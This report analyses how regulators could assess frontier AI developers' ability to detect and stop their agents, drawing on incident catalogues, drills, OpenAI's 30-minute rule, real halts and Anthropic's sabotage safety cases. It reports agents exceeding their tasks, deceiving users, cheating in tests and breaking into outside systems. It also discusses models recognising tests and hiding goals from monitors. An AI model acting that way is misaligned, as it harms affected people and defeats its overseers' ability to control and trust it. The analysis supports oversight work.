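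New models are also more capable. One measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that pace it grows about tenfold in a year. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely depends on how METR handles uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Last year's clean record therefore comes from agents that could handle only much shorter jobs. An agent that can work for a day on a customer's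 live systems can do more damage through the same bad habit than one that can work for only an hour or two.

Developers also differ in how much work their agents do. If a well-controlled developer's agents do ten times as much work as a weak one's, both should expect 0.2 severe incidents a year, so the yearly count can't distinguish them. A regulator would need to know incidents per million runs, or per hour of agent work. The kind of work matters too. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Even if Northmoor's agents tidied databases for years without a mistake, a hospital would learn little from that about how they would manage a pharmacy.

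Differences in detection can reverse what an incident implies about a developer. Suppose the well-controlled developer discloses all of its severe incidents and the weak one notices and discloses only a tenth. Both then have a visible rate of 0.02 a year, so the record cannot distinguish them. If the weak developer discloses only one in twenty, a reported incident is evidence of good control. The risk of misreading the record is greatest for incidents that stay inside the company. Some incidents never enter any developer's record. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October 2026 in which volunteers noticed what looked like an AI agent searching historical newspapers but could not identify the model or its operator.

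Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists model behavior as one of five sources of evidence that overseers now rely on. The report, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

### Who looks and who discloses

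Several groups have tried to count AI incidents, and their totals depend heavily on where they looked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Eighteen of the 44 cases come from METR's own capability tests. Its staff had found more than 100 cases of cheating in those tests and, after a quick review, chose the ones that seemed most interesting. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and participating companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. None comes from Google or Meta. Anthropic's large share is more likely due to its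 publishing the most detail than to its agents behaving worst.

METR had a language model grade each of the 44 cases for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is good news about these cases, but a case in which the agent had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to be included. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

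In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) instead searched users' posts on the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its users or developers do not share, and of related behavior such as ignoring an order to stop. Their search terms returned 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026, all with an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored those from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or higher, the level at which scheming or something like it seemed more plausible than an ordinary mistake. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents. Most were weak cases, with 516 scoring exactly 5, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9.

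The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 at the start to 319 at the end. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of misbehaving AI does not fully explain the increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not conclude that models had become worse. People were also using more agents and giving them more to do, and they may have become more likely to post good evidence. Nobody can calculate an incident rate without also knowing how many sessions went well.

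The researchers' sample is also skewed, because X attracts programmers and AI enthusiasts, and professionals often cannot share what happens at work. A screenshot can be fake, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may simply have misunderstood its instructions. The researchers believe the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, by an unknown amount. Drug regulators have long had similar trouble with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors, and under official guidance, companies should not use the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. It seems wise not to use the researchers' count to judge how common AI incidents are, either.

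Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a second collection of public posts, counts 3,607 user reports, excluding posts from X. Most come from programmers' bug reports and discussion forums. A language model sorted them into fourteen kinds of misbehavior and rated the harm as negligible in 41% of them and severe in 3.4% (121 reports). The site describes them as "reports, not verified events". Its total is about five times that of Shaffer Shane and colleagues because it covers other platforms, a longer period and a broader range of behavior, so the gap isn't evidence of how often agents misbehave.

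The AI Incident Database covers an even broader range of incidents. Entry 1,697 concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. This is human misuse of a tool, so it has no bearing on whether a frontier developer can control its agents. Yet the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, probably because it relies heavily on news stories. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) add that reporting to such databases is voluntary and that the databases usually lack the agent's logs and reasoning, which makes it hard to establish why something went wrong.

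Developers' own disclosures can change the incident totals. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents involving its agents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the company's first reports under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI's public record became worse because the company had become more open. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report from later that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many may prove trivial, but the figure shows that the public catalogues contain only a small part of developers' records.

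### Near misses and small failures

A regulator can learn from minor incidents without waiting for severe ones. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation, healthcare and industry collect near misses as well as accidents, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that minor scheming can give early warning in the same way. Suppose one in every hundred oversteps by an agent turns into a severe incident. A weak developer with 0.2 severe incidents a year then has 20 oversteps a year, and a well-controlled one with 0.02 has two. As the last row of the table shows, a regulator who could count the oversteps would need six weeks without one, rather than twelve years without a severe incident, to be 90% confident.

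This works only if the same share of oversteps becomes severe incidents at both companies, and good controls reduce that share. If Northmoor's agents overstep 20 times a year but its engineers stop all but one in a thousand before serious harm results, Northmoor has 0.02 severe incidents a year. It is then as safe as the developer with two oversteps, though the count of oversteps would make it look weak. A regulator should therefore also ask how many oversteps the company stopped, and how. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active when an agent misbehaved. With that information, a regulator could tell whether the company's controls or luck prevented serious harm in a near miss.

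Small failures may also have different causes from large ones. A developer can improve its record by fixing every common overstep without fixing the faults that appear once in thousands of years of running. Frequent small failures can show that a developer is careless much sooner than severe incidents would, but their absence is less useful for showing that it is safe from a disaster nobody has seen before.

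Counting near misses gives companies another reason not to look for them. To remedy this, an outsider could draw, say, 3,000 runs at random from each company's logs and check them all by the same method. If a sample contained no oversteps, the rule of three would put that company's rate below about 0.1%, and the company could not have improved the result by monitoring less. Southwick could still undermine the comparison by keeping logs only for the tenth of its agents' work that it monitors, so the regulator would first have to specify what developers must record.

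## What must a developer show to prove it can stop its systems?

An outsider could sample Southwick's logs to estimate how often its agents overstep, but the sample would not show whether anyone at the company could stop one. Stopping an agent takes four steps. A monitor must cover the work in which the agent misbehaves, and it must flag the behavior. Someone with stop authority must receive the alert and order a halt in time to prevent harm. The halt must then work on every running copy of the agent.

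### From warning to shutdown

Suppose a developer's monitors cover 80% of its agents' work and flag 90% of the dangerous events within that work. If 70% of those flags lead to a timely order to stop, and 95% of those orders succeed, the chance of stopping a dangerous event is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 48%. Each figure might look respectable in a safety report, yet the developer would fail to stop more than half of the dangerous events.

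Perfect shutdown tools would raise the share of dangerous events this developer can stop only from 48% to 50%. If 95% of flags led to a timely order, the share would rise to 65%. To stop 90% of dangerous events with four equally reliable steps, the developer would need each step to succeed about 97.4% of the time. While its monitors miss a fifth of the events, improving the later steps cannot raise the share above 80%.

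The true chance may be lower than 48%, because that figure depends on dangerous events being spread evenly across the agents' work. If half of them happen in the unmonitored fifth, the monitors cover only 50% of the events, and the chance of stopping one falls to 30%. OpenAI had this problem in July 2026, when agents it was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, but it was not running those monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in. A coverage figure based on hours of work could therefore have been high that month despite this gap.

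### Documents, demonstrations and drills

A developer can support its claims about each step with a document, a demonstration based on real records, or a drill in which a tester plants a violation and times the response.

| Step | Document | Demonstration | What a drill measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A policy on which work the developer monitors | A list of all running jobs, matched against the monitors' logs | Share of violations, planted in randomly chosen jobs, that a monitor has the chance to see |
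| Detection | A description of the monitor and its thresholds | The monitor's results on recordings of past misbehavior | Share of new planted violations that it flags, and the number of false alarms |
| Escalation | An escalation path and a staff rota | Time-stamped records of real alerts and decisions | Minutes from the flag to a decision by someone with stop authority |
| Shutdown | A procedure and a named person who may use it | Records of a past halt | Minutes until the last copy stops, and whether any copy restarts |

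To prove coverage, a developer should take its list of running jobs from a source the monitoring team does not control, such as the records of who is using the company's computers. Otherwise, a job the team has forgotten will be missing from both the list and the logs, and comparing them will not reveal it.

Detection is hard to demonstrate. OpenAI ran its current monitors on records of the July incident and found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is evidence that the monitors can recognize such behavior. But OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for that behavior, so the result may not carry over to a different kind of incident. Planted violations that the monitoring team has never seen would be a fairer test. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns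 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

A drill also needs enough planted violations to give a precise estimate. Suppose a tester plants 20 violations that the monitors flag, and 14 of them lead to a timely order to stop. The observed rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. With the other three steps unchanged, the overall chance of stopping an event would lie between 31% and 60%. If the success rate were the same across 200 planted violations, that range would narrow to roughly 43% to 52%. Two hundred surprise drills a year would exhaust the night staff, but a developer could automate many of the tests of coverage and detection and reserve the staff for fewer, more realistic drills.

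Halting a large training run is expensive, so a developer will prefer to rehearse a shutdown on a small one. This is a weaker test, because a small run may use fewer machines and have fewer copies to find. A developer can also pass all four steps and still fail the customer. Northmoor's engineer got her alert in six minutes and stopped the agent, but it had already deleted the records. A drill should therefore record how much the agent could have done before it stopped.

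### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI published a rule for the escalation step. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

The rule's main strength is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. Under an ordinary procedure, an engineer who can't tell whether an alert is real may let the run continue and check again later. On June 27, before the break-in, on-call staff had traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the same finding should lead to a pause, provided OpenAI classes the alert as severe.

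Thirty minutes may still be too long. OpenAI's technical report on the incident sets a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an agent could conceivably work for an hour before anyone paused it. During the July incident, one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer. They point out that delay can defeat a control that would otherwise work, and one of their concerns is a 30-minute monitoring delay, given how fast agents act. OpenAI plans to address this by ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually by making shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

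The rule will also put pressure on the staff who apply it. Suppose monitors raise ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, and staff can clear six of the false ones within 30 minutes of each alert. They will pause four activities a week, three of them needlessly. Researchers whose runs keep getting paused will want staff to clear alerts faster or class fewer of them as severe. An auditor could check for this by asking how many alerts OpenAI downgraded, how many it cleared within 30 minutes, and how often a cleared alert later turned out to be real.

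OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success). For its stronger Astra-class models, the requirement covers all use with tools. For now, this rule exists mostly on paper. Response times from real alerts or unannounced drills would show whether staff follow it.

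### What government agencies recommend

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on October 12, 2026, sets out where the institute thinks new practices are most urgently needed. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during a model's development. Checks that begin just before a public release would miss those risks. The institute hopes to develop best practice with companies rather than impose requirements itself, and that best practice could later inform formal standards.

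In August the institute reported that its own agents had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the evaluations and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

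American agencies have published a more detailed list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices:

1. Design and implement technical controls.
2. Prepare the organization and its staff to respond.
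3. Monitor for unexpected activity.
4. Validate and secure the monitors.
5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence.
6. Limit and shut down undesired activity.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly.

The more detailed advice under the first two headings includes building ways to stop an agent quickly, scoring incidents and near misses by severity, and running drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems test the controls, but using AI testers only where a test that goes out of bounds could not harm critical systems. A developer that followed all of this advice would have most of what an outsider needs to estimate the four rates, but it could still keep the drill results to itself because the practices are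 voluntary.

### Who can order a stop, and who can overrule it?

Public documents are much clearer about how developers monitor their systems than about who can stop them. Carlucci and colleagues described a typical frontier developer using public sources, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They found a fairly detailed account of access controls, monitoring and code review, but no mention of who carries out a decision to pause or restrict a system. They found that someone may temporarily widen a model's use before an audit, but found no counterpart who may narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues allow that such people may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't check.

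OpenAI has disclosed part of its arrangement for stopping its systems. Staff who receive a severe alert can end the experiments involved, so an engineer can halt an evaluation at night. Larger questions go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, which assesses models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Executives can apparently reject its advice, in which case the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees safety and security would have to intervene. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

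How a developer restarts its systems matters as much as whether it can stop them. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on July 5, repaired it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents regained internet access the next day and then broke into Hugging Face. A halt may be only a short delay if the person who wants the results can also approve the restart. The AI Security Institute handled its own pause more carefully, announcing its conditions for resuming in advance and taking until about October 1 to restart most of the work.

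To show that executives cannot overrule a stop on their own, a developer could require a second body to approve any restart and give only that body the technical permissions to carry it out. It could also let an auditor see every case in which safety staff recommended a halt, including those managers refused. A record with no refusals would prove little if safety staff had never recommended an expensive halt. A drill can also test part of this. The tester plants a violation, has a senior manager phone the engineer to ask her to wait until morning before stopping the agent, and records whether she stops it anyway.

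To learn whether a chief executive would accept a halt that sets work back by months, outsiders have to look at real halts. A drill can't show this, because everyone involved knows it will end.

### Four real halts

| Halt | What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Main evidence it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A public product | Behavior after release | OpenAI | Ability to restore an earlier version |
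| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A public model | Government order | A government | Ability to obey an outside order |
| OpenAI's pause, after July 2026 | Internal evaluations and training | Security alert, after a break-in | OpenAI | Ability to find and stop internal copies; willingness to bear a cost after an incident |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | A training run that had not begun | A higher internal standard | Anthropic | Willingness to bear a cost without an incident |

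OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI says it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked well, partly because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had an older version ready, so customers never lost the service. OpenAI did less well before the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good.

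The government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the decision came from outside Anthropic. An order like this tests only whether a company can carry out a shutdown, because the company can obey without having noticed a problem or having anyone on staff willing to act. The useful measurements are the hours between the order and the model's last answer, and whether access through other companies' services ended at the same time. Not every government can give such an order. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

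OpenAI's response in July 2026 tested more of the sequence. After an alert on July 19, staff stopped the running evaluations, and on July 20 they blocked that evaluation. By July 23 they reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models at issue. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. Staff then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut down this last known copy on July 29, ten days after the alert. OpenAI could not stop a copy it had overlooked, however good its tools were, and in late August it was still building tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company.

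OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks according to Kahn (2026). Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on August 26, and OpenAI acknowledged significant cost and delays to its research. The pause is decent evidence that its leaders will give up valuable time after a serious public failure, but weaker evidence that they would do so after an internal warning that outsiders hadn't heard about.

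Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that last point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wrote that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not a response to any incident (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

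The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers the essay a step in the right direction but wants a much longer slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require international coordination because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. A six-week delay could therefore set Anthropic back a good deal in the race and still remove little of the risk, so a regulator should not judge the benefit of a delay by how far it sets the developer back.

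The delay also provides little evidence about whether Anthropic can stop a run in progress, because nobody had to detect a problem, wake an engineer or find stray copies. The announcement came from the chief executive, so it does not show whether anyone below him could have forced the decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and cofounder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had criticized an earlier slowdown at Anthropic for a related reason, telling Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not only ad hoc decisions to slow down. A developer could make a voluntary delay easier to verify by stating beforehand what would trigger it, what would end it, and who outside the company would confirm that both conditions had been met.

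### Products, internal runs and open weights

A developer that is good at withdrawing a public product may be bad at stopping an internal run. To withdraw a product, a company closes access on servers it controls, and millions of users may help it notice a problem. An internal run has no outside users to complain. Its copies may be spread across several research teams' projects, and the people who would have to stop it may be the ones who most want it to finish. OpenAI quickly restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, but that would have been a poor guide to how long it would need to find every copy of an internal model a year later.

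Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can remove the files from its website and stop offering the model as a service, but it can't recall copies that other people have made. The Commons committee describes such models as difficult to control once released and lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. In terms of the four steps, the developer's coverage of downloaded copies is close to zero, so its chance of stopping a dangerous event on them is too, however good its monitors and night shift are.

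A developer can reliably stop an open-weight model only before publishing its weights. It would need to name someone who can block the release and show that this person gets the test results in time to do so. The tests should also cover the model with its safeguards removed, since people who download it can modify it. If the developer first offered the model only through its own servers, it could monitor how people used it and still withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, a regulator gains little by asking how quickly its engineers respond to alerts.

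## What can a safety case establish?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as drill results and monitoring logs, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is needed because the evidence alone does not show that the system is safe. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, British regulations first required safety cases in 1984, for industrial sites with major accident hazards, and the practice later spread to nuclear power, railways and aviation. The operator writes the case to convince both itself and the regulator. This suits management-based regulation, because the regulator can let each firm choose its own safeguards and still make it explain why they are enough.

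### How a case is built

Suppose Northmoor wants to sell its pharmacy agent to another hospital. The top claim in its safety case might be that a wrong dose will reach a patient in fewer than one in 500 difficult prescriptions. The claim has to specify the setting, for instance that Northmoor's monitor is running and a pharmacist checks every order. If the hospital stopped staffing a pharmacist at night, the case would no longer cover the night shift. The claim also needs a risk tolerance, here one in 500, which the hospital or its regulator has to set because no experiment can determine how much risk to accept.

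Northmoor supports the top claim with three subclaims: the agent gets the dose wrong on one in ten difficult prescriptions, the monitor misses one wrong dose in ten, and so does the pharmacist. Northmoor has evidence for each, such as the agent's answers on old prescriptions and the results of drills with planted errors. It then needs an argument linking them to the top claim. A patient gets the wrong dose only if all three fail, so Northmoor multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1 and gets 0.001, or one in 1,000, which is half the risk the hospital will accept.

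The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose the monitor and the pharmacist both check the dose against the patient's weight in the same hospital record. When the record is out of date, both approve the wrong dose. If all their misses have this cause, they always fail together, and the pharmacist's check adds nothing. The risk is then 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100, which is five times the hospital's limit. If the agent also took the weight from that record, all three could fail together, and the risk could be as high as one in ten.

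All of Northmoor's evidence was accurate, but its argument was mistaken. An inspector who tested the monitor and the pharmacist separately would find a 10% failure rate for each, whether or not they failed together. To find out, Northmoor would have to test both on the same errors. If it planted 1,000 wrong doses, the monitor would miss about 100. The pharmacist should catch about 90 of those if the failures are independent, and none if they all share a cause. Even if the pharmacist caught half, the risk would be one in 200, which is still too high.

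### Why might an AI system be safe?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the arguments a developer could make about catastrophic harm into four kinds. The AI Security Institute began sketching safety cases for frontier AI the same year, including one for the claim that a model is not capable enough to add much to the danger of cyberattacks.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Main evidence | How it can go wrong |
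|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Tests of what the system can do | The tests understate its abilities |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe given the safeguards around it | Drills, and testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards | The system finds a method the testers did not try |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause serious harm but behaves as it should | Its behavior, its training and studies of its inner workings | The system behaves differently outside tests |
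| Deference | Credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe | The advisors' past accuracy | The advisors are wrong, or have the same faults |

Only the control argument is mainly about the developer's capacity. Southwick could make a sound inability argument for a weak model without hiring night-shift staff. A trustworthiness argument depends heavily on the track record, because the developer has to show how the model behaves when it could do harm.

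Clymer and colleagues ordered the four kinds of argument by how powerful an AI system each could cover, starting with inability arguments for the weakest systems. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why inability and control arguments should eventually fail. An inability argument stops working once the system gains the relevant ability. A control argument assumes that the system can't do better than a red team, the testers who play the part of a hostile system. That assumption becomes hard to defend once the system is about as capable as human experts. The paper concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue that their systems are trustworthy.

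If this is right, evidence of control capacity will be least conclusive for the most capable systems, though still worth having. A monitor that catches only half of a very capable system's attempts at harm can't support a safety case on its own, but it makes each attempt half as likely to succeed.

Deference has played only a small part so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's risk assessment. Claude criticized parts of the argument, and Anthropic did not base its conclusion on Claude's approval.

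### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Some of the most detailed published examples concern sabotage, meaning that a model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the top claim is that this risk is "very low but not negligible". The report covers heavy use of the model inside Anthropic as well as use by customers, including governments and other AI developers. It leaves out harm that people cause on purpose. Anthropic considers eight ways in which sabotage might happen, such as the model corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of its successors, and makes four general claims:

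1. Models trained with Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently.
2. Anthropic's tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason out of sight or carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security.

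The first two are trustworthiness arguments, the third is an inability argument, and the fourth combines inability with control. To support the first, Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score each of its training environments from 0 to 100 for how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the outside world. No environment scored above 18. Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model consistently or subtly harmful.

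METR had an unredacted copy of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the top claim but finds "significant" issues in the reasoning behind three of the four general claims, meaning problems that add meaningful uncertainty without overturning the report's conclusion. METR agreed or mostly agreed with the first, second and fourth general claims, and was "uncertain" about the third, that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals.

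One of METR's two major objections was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's tests as tests. The model had also cheated and misbehaved in minor ways that the alignment assessment had not caught, so more such behavior might have gone unnoticed. METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. The main evidence was a small employee survey, which METR did not expect to reliably detect worrying new abilities.

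METR also learned privately that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

METR accepted the conclusion partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents, and wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. But according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access to a real outside system in January, during a cyber test that it had been told was a simulation. Anthropic discovered this only in August, so it had written its February case without knowing about a relevant event. The discovery does not contradict METR's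 remark, which was about public use.

### The claim that supports the others

Much of the case depended on the claim METR doubted most in February. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, a clean test result would mean little, and monitors and months of normal use would be less reassuring too. Concealment could defeat several safeguards at once, as the outdated weight record did in the pharmacy.

Anthropic's other reports depend on similar claims. In the first report, a 2025 pilot covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low but disputes how widely this claim applies, because a model might not need to write out simple reasoning about a bad goal. The August 2026 report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat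 more capable internal model, begins its argument with the claim that models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Mowshowitz found a second dependence of this kind. Anthropic claims that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had widespread misalignment that nobody knew about. He replies that such misalignment would by definition have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably not have dealt with it either. His objection is stronger against safeguards that require someone to notice a problem than against limits on what a model can access, which apply whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

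| Anthropic's case | Its rating of the risk | What METR accepted | What METR disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Very low | The rating | That Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low but not negligible | The rating | The strength of the alignment tests; the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities |
| Misalignment, Mythos 5 and an internal model (August 2026) | Low | That the risk is low | The methodology |
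| Automated AI research (August 2026) | Low | That the risk of catastrophe was low | Whether the models had crossed a warning threshold |

Each time, METR agreed with the overall rating but found fault with the reasoning. METR had its own measurements of the models' abilities, so it might have reached the same conclusion from a worse report. Its agreement therefore shows less about the quality of Anthropic's arguments than a reader of the headlines might think.

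The two reviews of the August report also differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

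METR reviewed the section on automated AI research using extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also objected to the February case on this subject. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the use of survey evidence and points out that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A regulator should probably care more about whether the models crossed the threshold than about the overall risk rating, because developers tie their promised precautions to thresholds.

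### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He later recounted in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) that leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe.

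The Nimrod's safety case was only eighteen months old. According to the Review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, producing it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case, with the defense technology firm QinetiQ as independent advisor, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes him calling it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

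In passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In his view, the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe, so writing the safety case became paperwork.

Thirty years of flying did show that such fires were rare, but the aircraft had changed during that time. Human Factors 101 notes that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks introduced by modifications, including the one that let the Nimrod refuel in the air. The record also contained earlier incidents and warning signs that, as Risktec reports, should have alerted people to the danger. The assessors took reassurance from the absence of a disaster and gave too little weight to these warnings.

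Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. He may have been somewhat too confident, since he was investigating after the fire and knew where to look, while the original assessors had to search the whole aircraft. Still, the accident shows that a regulator can't judge a safety case by its length or cost, or by whether an independent firm was involved.

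Anthropic also argues from past success, counting the good behavior of earlier models as evidence about Opus 4.6. Unlike the Nimrod's assessors, it specified when the argument holds. The earlier model must have had similar training, must not have been dramatically less capable, and must have shown no significant warning signs despite close study. METR could therefore dispute a particular condition, and it replied that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 were too large for that model's behavior to provide strong assurance.

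### Challenge, doubt and revision

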